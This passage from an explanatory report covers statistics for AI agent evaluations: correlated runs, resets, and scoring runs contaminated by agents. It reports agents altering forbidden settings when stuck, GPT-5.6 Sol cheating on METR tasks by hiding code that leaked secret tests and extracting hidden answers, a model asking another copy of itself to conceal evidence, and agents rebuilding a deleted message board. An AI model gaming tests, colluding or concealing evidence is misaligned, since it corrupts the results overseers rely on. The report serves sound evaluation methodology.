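where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect.

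Suppose the company spreads its 200 runs over 20 servers, with ten runs on each, and doesn't reset a server between its runs. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 runs are worth about 54 independent ones. If 134 runs pass (67%), the intervals are:

| Correlation within a server | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
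| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 60–74% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 58–76% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 54 | 54–80% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 20 | 46–88% |

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. It is higher than most values in educational research, where the groups are often classes and most correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. But figures in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggest that 0.3 is plausible for AI evaluations. MGSM, one of the benchmarks he analysed, contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of each problem as a group made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. Those were related questions rather than runs on a shared server, so the company should still estimate the correlation from its own data.

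Twenty groups are too few to do this well. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which the standard methods tend to underestimate the uncertainty. An interval the company calculates from its 20 servers will therefore probably be too narrow.

Adding groups helps more than enlarging them, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises for trials that randomise whole classes or hospital departments. If the company doubles the runs on each of its 20 servers, to 400 in total, the effective sample size rises only from 54 to 60. If it spreads the 400 runs evenly across 40 servers instead, the effective sample size rises to 108.

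Finding no forbidden changes is also weaker evidence when runs are linked. If the evaluators find none in 200 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.5%. If the runs are linked and the effective sample size is only 54, that limit rises to about 5.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that using the effective sample size this way is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation between runs directly.

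Dependence between runs can also distort measures of consistency. Suppose a service passes a task 75% of the time, and the company wants to know how often it would pass three times in a row. If the runs are independent, the answer is 0.75³, or about 42%. If the first run leaves the service in a state that makes the next two repeat its result, all three will pass 75% of the time, and the service will look far more consistent than it is.

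The design effect corrects the width of the interval but not the pass rate. If the first run on each server leaves behind a setting that helps the other nine, the 67% pass rate is too high for a customer who uses the service without that setting, no matter how many servers the company adds. The same problem occurred in Casheekar and Tangirala's replay, where sharing the service lowered run B's average score by 0.75 and counting each pair as one unit did not correct the drop.

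Runs can also be correlated without affecting each other. Anthropic gives the example of several runs failing because the environment has too little memory. AISI's misconfigured prompts may have had a similar effect, since they led agents in a number of runs to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. Keeping runs apart doesn't remove this kind of correlation, so evaluators still have to allow for it.

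### When to reset, group or leave a result unresolved

The company should reset the service between runs if it wants to know how the service works for a customer who arrives at a fresh copy. The order of the steps matters:

1. The harness waits until every pending operation has finished or failed, or cancels it and gets confirmation.
2. It restores the snapshot.
3. It compares the restored service with the snapshot.
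4. It starts the next run.

Some benchmarks keep one run from affecting another by replacing the whole environment. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on desktop tasks, destroys the container after each task and starts the next one from a clean image. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) stops the agent's container before it starts the scoring environment, so no program left running there can interfere with the scoring.

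Giving each run its own customers and hotels takes less work than a full reset, but it doesn't help with settings that apply to the whole service. Cleaning up also does little if runs can still affect each other afterward. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that after OpenAI deleted its agents' message board, the agents built another one by a different method.

Evaluators can check whether they have missed a way for one run to affect another by running the tasks in several random orders. If a task passes more often after one particular task than after others, something is probably carrying over. Changing the order won't reveal an effect that has already reached every run.

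Grouping sessions makes sense when evaluators want to measure what persists between them. *AgentCanary* (2026) tests, among other things, whether an attack planted in one session takes effect in a later one, so it keeps state between sessions of the same task and isolates it from other tasks. Each set of connected sessions then counts as one observation.

If evaluators can't stop runs from affecting each other, they can also group them, but only if runs in different groups can't affect each other. The booking company's 20 servers would not count as 20 groups if they all used the same customer database. All of AISI's agents could reach the same public website, so in the worst case its 122 runs form a single group, from which evaluators can't estimate how much the result would vary.

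Evaluators should leave a result unresolved when they can't find out how an operation ended. Suppose 134 bookings succeed, 60 fail and 6 are still pending when the company has to report. The pass rate in these runs is then between 67% and 70%. If the company's rule is to delay its launch when fewer than 75% pass, it can decide now, because the pending bookings can't change the answer. If the threshold is 68%, it has to wait or report that the result is undecided.

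The company may repeat a run if an outage caused the uncertainty. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) repeats only runs that failed because of the infrastructure, and reports its scores with and without the repeats. The company would need to reset the booking service before each repeat, because the first attempt may already have charged the card.

Waiting is sometimes unsafe. If a pending test booking is about to reach a real hotel, the evaluators should cancel it at once, even though they will never learn whether it would have succeeded. They should record the cancellation so that nobody later counts it as a fault in the service.

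## What can be concluded from contaminated results?

The booking company's agent changed a setting in 30 of its 200 runs. The company knows which runs these were, but it still has to report a pass rate. Its results are:

| Runs | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, unaltered | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Hard, unaltered | 21 | 70 | 30% |
| Hard, setting changed | 27 | 30 | 90% |

Across all runs, the service passed 128 out of 200, or 64%. Without the altered runs, it passed 101 out of 170, or 59.4%. If the company counts the altered runs as failures, the rate is 101 out of 200, or 50.5%. All three rates are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The company wants to know how often the service makes the right booking with the setting that customers get.

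### Why trials distrust dropping the cases that went wrong

Patients in clinical trials forget pills, switch drugs and drop out, so statisticians have to decide whom to count. In an *intention-to-treat* analysis, they count every patient in their randomly assigned group, whatever the patient took. In a *per-protocol* analysis, they count only the patients who followed the protocol closely enough.

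A per-protocol analysis of a drug trial leaves out people who didn't take the drug as instructed, because a drug can't help people who don't take it. This can mislead, since people who follow instructions differ from people who don't. The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial in men who had survived a heart attack, published an example in 1980. Among men assigned to the drug clofibrate, 15% of those who took at least 80% of their pills died within five years, compared with 25% of those who took fewer. In the placebo group the figures were 15% and 28%, so the men who took their pills evidently had better prospects for reasons other than the drug.

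An agent that changes something only when it gets stuck creates a similar selection effect, because the runs it leaves unchanged are disproportionately the ones that went smoothly.

Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this selection, but it depends on comparing two randomly assigned groups. The booking test has only one group, so counting all 200 runs mixes results from two versions of the service. Even a comparison of two groups can mislead. Suppose the old version of the service would pass 55% of tasks without repairs, and the agent's repairs raise that to 64%. A new version that passes 64% without repairs would look no better than the old one. For a similar reason, statisticians don't rely on intention-to-treat alone when a trial is meant to show that two drugs work equally well.

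Deciding which results to drop after seeing them can make an ineffective change look like an improvement. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, simulated a rule for deciding whether a modified coding agent is better than the original. When the modification had no effect and tasks were otherwise alike, the rule wrongly approved it less than 2% of the time. When the simulated evaluators first removed the tasks with the worst results, the rule wrongly approved it 32% of the time with 72 tasks and 41% of the time with 200, so adding tasks did not reduce the error.

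### Estimands and the five strategies

In 2019 the ICH, which issued the trial guidelines discussed earlier, added a framework called E9(R1) to its guidance on statistics. Under this framework, researchers should define their *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a method of analysis. The definition covers the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the number that summarises it, and the handling of *intercurrent events*, which are events after the start of treatment that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists.

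In a trial of a painkiller, for example, a patient may take a second, "rescue" drug. The researchers can still record her pain, but the score no longer reflects the first drug alone. The agent's change to the setting does the same to a pass. E9(R1) describes five strategies for such events:

| Strategy | What the pain trial measures | Question about the booking service | Answer from the 200 runs |
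|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Pain, whether or not patients took the rescue drug | How often do tasks pass when this agent may change settings? | 64% |
| Hypothetical | Pain if no rescue drug had been available | How often would tasks pass if the agent had left the setting alone? | Depends on an assumption about the 30 altered runs |
| Composite | Pain relief without a rescue drug; taking it counts as failure | How often do tasks pass without a forbidden change? | 50.5% |
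| While on treatment | Pain up to the moment of rescue | How did the service perform before the change? | Pass counts can't answer this |
| Principal stratum | Pain in patients who would never need rescue | How often do tasks pass if they are ones where the agent would leave the setting alone? | 59.4%, if the agent would treat each task the same way again |

The company's question is the hypothetical one, so its full estimand is the share of these 200 tasks, half of them hard, that would end with the right booking if nobody changed the service's settings.

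The "while on treatment" strategy suits measurements that build up during a run. If the company were counting error messages per request, it could use the requests before the change and ignore the later ones. A booking can be judged right or wrong only at the end of a run, so ignoring everything after the change would leave nothing to score.

Dropping the altered runs gives an answer only for the principal stratum. That answer may not apply to customers' requests, which can include tasks where an agent would be tempted to change something. It is also unreliable, because an agent that left the setting alone in one run might change it the next time it gets the same task.

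Because the agent is the tester here, a composite figure that includes its changes to the system as failures would count against the service for something the agent did. The figure is tempting because it seems strict, and it makes sense when the agent is being graded, since the agent is then penalized for its own violation.

### What each figure assumes about the altered runs

Let *r* be the share of the 30 altered runs that would have passed with the original setting. The pass rate that the company wants is then

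pass rate = (101 + 30*r*) / 200

Everything except *r* is known, so each way of handling the altered runs amounts to a guess about *r*.

| Method | Result | Assumed *r* | What the company would have to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count altered runs as failures | 50.5% | 0% | None of the 30 would have passed |
| Reweight by difficulty | 55% | 30% | They would have passed as often as the other hard runs |
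| Drop altered runs | 59.4% | 59.4% | They would have passed as often as the unaltered runs, most of which are easy |
| Count everything as it stands | 64% | 90% | The change made no difference to the pass rate |
| Count altered runs as passes | 65.5% | 100% | All 30 would have passed |

Dropping the altered runs makes the service look better than it is because they were all on hard tasks. Half of the company's tasks are easy, but 100 of the 170 remaining runs (59%) are on easy tasks. If the agent had changed the setting in 15 easy and 15 hard runs, dropping them would have kept the balance between easy and hard tasks. If it had changed only easy runs, dropping them would have made the service look worse than it is. Contamination on hard tasks is a real concern because METR (2026) found in its June progress report that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs of tasks that take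 people many hours.

*Reweighting* restores the balance. The company calculates the pass rate of the unaltered runs separately for each level of difficulty, and then combines the rates in the proportions of the original test:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

This is a better estimate than 59.4%, but it is probably still too high. The agent presumably changed the setting when it was stuck, so the 30 altered tasks may have been harder than the other hard ones. If only 10% of them would have passed, the overall rate would be 52%. The company could use finer groups, for instance by comparing altered refund tasks only with unaltered ones. With too many groups, however, some will have no unaltered runs to compare with.

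If the company makes no assumption about *r*, the pass rate for these 200 tasks lies between 50.5% and 65.5%. The range is 15 points wide because 15% of the runs were altered. If the company is confident that the new setting never made a booking fail, it can lower the upper end to 64%, since the three altered runs that failed would also have failed without it.

The range may be enough for a decision. If the company will launch only above 70%, the service fails whatever *r* is. If the threshold is 60%, *r* would have to be at least 63% for the service to pass. That is more than twice the pass rate of the unaltered hard runs, and few people would believe it. Clinical trial statisticians call this a *tipping-point analysis*. They work out how extreme an assumption would have to be to reverse the conclusion, then judge whether that assumption is believable.

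These estimates do not account for sampling error. If the 200 tasks are a sample of what customers will ask for, and the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval around the reweighted 55% is about 48% to 62%. Adding the same kind of margin to both ends of the assumption-free range widens it to about 45% to 72%.

The company can also measure *r* by replaying the 30 runs on an untouched copy of the service. If 10 pass, as in the earlier replay example, *r* is 33% and the overall rate is 55.5%.

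### Penalties, fixed denominators and matched sets

Published evaluations handle contaminated runs in different ways. *PostTrainBench* gives a flagged run the untrained model's score, so an agent that breaks the rules gets no credit for improvement. This is a composite strategy, meaning that it counts the violation as part of the outcome. It is reasonable here because the agent being graded is the one that broke the rules.

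The size of the penalty depends on the benchmark. On BFCL, which tests function calling, the untrained models average 1.5% and the models that Claude Opus 4.6 trained average 75.9%, so a flag removes nearly the whole score. On a set of competition maths problems, the averages are 1.7% and 5.0%, so a flag removes only about 3 percentage points. A flag could even raise the score of the models that Kimi K2 Thinking trained for school maths, because they averaged 14.8%, below the 20.4% they would have scored without training.

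The penalty also changes what the average measures. Eight of Opus 4.6's flags were on HumanEval, the set of programming exercises, where it had twelve runs. If each flag was for a different run, two thirds of the scores behind its HumanEval average of 24.7% come from untrained models. That average is a poor measure of how well Opus 4.6 can teach a small model to program, though it is a fair result for a competition with rules.

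Another approach is to fix the denominator in advance. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, tested an agent that controls a simulated robot arm, running it ten times on each of 40 tasks. Their registered measure included every run they launched. Three runs were lost when the simulator's sessions expired, and these counted as failures, so the main result was 56 out of 400, or 14.0%. They also report 56 out of 397, or 14.11%, but only as a diagnostic that can't replace the main result.

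A fault in the simulator, not the agent, contaminated these runs, but dropping them has the same effect on a smaller scale. All three came from the hardest of four groups of tasks, where the agent succeeded once in 100 runs. Weighting the groups equally gives 14.01%, so about 0.1 percentage points of the difference comes from having fewer hard runs. The choice of rule hardly matters when three runs out of 400 are lost, but it matters more for the booking company, which has lost 30 out of 200.

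Chen and colleagues count running out of time as a failure by the agent, not an infrastructure fault. They treat the 66 runs in which the agent asked for unavailable human help the same way. When they compare two versions of an agent and a fault may have affected one version's run of a task, they discard the other version's run too, because otherwise the two averages would cover different tasks.

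Comparing systems only where all of them have a valid score can discard a lot of data when there are many systems. *EvoX* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared six agent harnesses on 132 tasks with six models, giving 792 combinations of task and model. Excluding invalid runs and confirmed answer leaks left 691 combinations where all six harnesses had a valid score. On these, the paper's own harness, EvoX, came first with 56.2%, and a harness called Pi came second with 55.9%. The strength of this method is that every harness is scored on the same combinations. But EvoX's lead amounts to about two combinations, and 101 are missing, so the result doesn't establish which of the two would have come first on the full set.

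A *sensitivity analysis* reports the result under several rules, so that readers can see how much it depends on the choice of rule. Kim's second analysis, which left out the agents that had received another agent's files, is an example.

### When is a rerun fair?

If the company repeated a contaminated run, it wouldn't have to make any of these assumptions. Whether this is fair depends on what triggers the repeat. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants on errands in a simulated world of shops, clinics and restaurants. When that world failed for reasons outside the agent, they repeated the run on a clean account with the same task and configuration, and replaced the old run with the new one. When the graders couldn't settle whether a run had passed, they left it unmeasured and didn't repeat it.

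The distinction is sensible because a broken simulator is unrelated to how good the assistant is, while an ambiguous result may come from the assistant's own ambiguous behaviour. Repeating the run until the behaviour is easier to grade would remove a real feature of the assistant from the data.

Olieslagers and colleagues also discard no more than they need to. A language model played the user, and its mistakes changed a grade in 32 runs. They excluded each of these runs only from the measure that the mistake could have affected, either finishing the errand or respecting the user's wishes. The booking company can do the same, because a deleted line about response times ruins the measurement of speed, but the booking may still be sound.

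Repeating runs because they failed gives them a second chance to pass, which inflates the pass rate. Suppose the company repeats the 49 unaltered hard runs that failed because something may have gone wrong in them. If each has a 30% chance of passing, about 15 will, and the pass rate on those 70 tasks will rise from 30% to 51% without any improvement in the service.

How much selective repeats inflate a score depends on how many tasks the agent solves only some of the time. When Nguyen ran the same agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, it never solved 83 of them and always solved 10. A second chance could have helped only on the other 35. The share of such tasks differs between tests, so no standard correction exists.

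Repeating runs because the agent changed a setting can inflate the pass rate. Suppose an agent passes a hard task 30% of the time without changing the setting. In the other 70% of attempts it gets stuck, and half the time it then changes the setting. If the company repeats each altered run until the agent leaves the setting alone, it will keep runs in the proportion of 30 passes to 35 failures, a pass rate of 46%. This happens even if the company repeats every altered run without looking at its score. The agent changes the setting only when it is stuck, so discarding the altered runs removes half of the attempts that were going badly.

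The fair way is for the company to repeat all 30 altered runs once, including the 3 that failed, with the setting locked so the agent can't change it, and to accept the new results whatever they are. The other 170 runs remain comparable because the agent was allowed to change the setting but didn't. The company should also publish the original 30 results so readers can check that it repeated every altered run and nothing else.

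### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR faced a much harder version of this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

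METR's standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures. It also published the results of two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

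The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts did so much damage because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The booking company could reweight because it had 70 unaltered hard runs to stand in for the 30 altered ones, but METR had no data to reweight for those long tasks.

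Counting cheating as failure is a good way to measure the length of tasks a model completes within the rules. It is less suitable for judging the model's capability, since a model that cheats might also have been able to do the work honestly. This matters for a safety assessment, because the scoring can make the model look weaker than it is.

METR called none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. Using this outside evidence was sensible, but the check was not fully independent because OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

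### Changes that nobody detected

The range from 50.5% to 65.5% holds only if the company found every altered run. If its checks catch only three quarters of them, there were probably about 40 rather than the 30 it found, and about 10 of the supposedly clean runs were altered too.

In the worst case, all ten passed only because of the change, and the lower end falls to 91 out of 200, or 45.5%. If the changes instead made ten good bookings fail, the upper end rises to 141 out of 200, or 70.5%. Each undetected change can therefore widen the range by half a point at either end.

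The reweighted estimate is also vulnerable, because it uses the clean hard runs to stand in for the altered ones. If ten of the 21 passes counted as clean came from altered runs, the true pass rate for clean runs on hard tasks is 11 out of 60, or 18%. The overall estimate then falls from 55% to 49%, below what had seemed the lowest possible value.

False alarms do less harm to the range, since they only make it wider than necessary. They matter more under a penalty rule, where a mistaken flag can erase an honest agent's whole improvement. *PostTrainBench* acknowledges that its judge may produce both false alarms and missed violations.

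### When to declare an evaluation void

An evaluation is void for a particular question when the remaining evidence can't narrow the answer enough to be useful. If the agent had changed the setting in all 100 hard runs, the overall pass rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The company would have to start again, although the 80% pass rate on easy tasks would still be valid.

Losing the record is worse than losing a group of tasks. If the agent could edit both the log and the snapshots, the company can't tell which runs were altered, and even the easy runs are in doubt. Every run is also in doubt if the agent changed something they all share, such as the customer database, unless the company can tell when the change happened and use only the earlier runs. A damaged grader is less serious if the raw outputs survive, because the company can score them again.

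If a planted task gives the wrong result, the company should at least suspend the evaluation until someone finds the cause. If the cause affected only that task, the other results can be kept. If nobody can explain the error, the company has no reason to think the other 200 tasks were unaffected.

Researchers can also keep a contaminated result but state its limits. Because of their three lost runs, Chen and colleagues describe their 400 runs as a complete descriptive baseline that doesn't meet their strict standard for clean infrastructure, and they plan to run the whole set again. Their 14.0% still gives a rough idea of the agent's success rate.

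A company must decide whether to void an evaluation based on whether it was contaminated, not on its score. If it scraps contaminated evaluations only when the service does badly, it gives itself the same second chance as a company that repeats failed runs, except that it repeats all 200 runs in the evaluation.

### What the altered runs still show

The 30 altered runs are good evidence about what went wrong with the service, though they are poor evidence of its pass rate. Hard tasks passed 90% of the time with the new setting and 30% without it. The agent chose when to make the change, so the 60-point gap isn't a reliable measure of the setting's effect, but it is a strong reason to run all 100 hard tasks with each setting and compare the results.

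Contaminated results are also evidence about the agent, so an estimate of how often it alters the system should include every run, even those the company excluded from the pass rate. The agent changed the setting in 30 of 100 hard runs, so it probably does this on between 22% and 40% of such tasks, if the runs are independent. It never did so in 100 easy runs, which suggests a rate below about 3% on easy tasks. If the company deleted the contaminated runs, it would lose its best information about whether to use this agent again.

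It is easy to read too much into patterns in such data. *PostTrainBench* notes that Opus 4.6 never contaminated its work on SmolLM3, one of the four small models, and suggests that agents may choose where to cheat based on how trainable a model seems. But if twelve flagged runs were distributed at random among four models, at least one model would have none about one time in ten. The agent's stated reasons in the transcripts would be better evidence of a deliberate choice.

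METR believes its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol may not apply to other uses. Still, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI had also detected and reported incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, which suggests that OpenAI would notice worse misconduct too.

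If a later model produces far fewer contaminated runs, it may have stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. METR says a conventional test before release can't distinguish between these explanations, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
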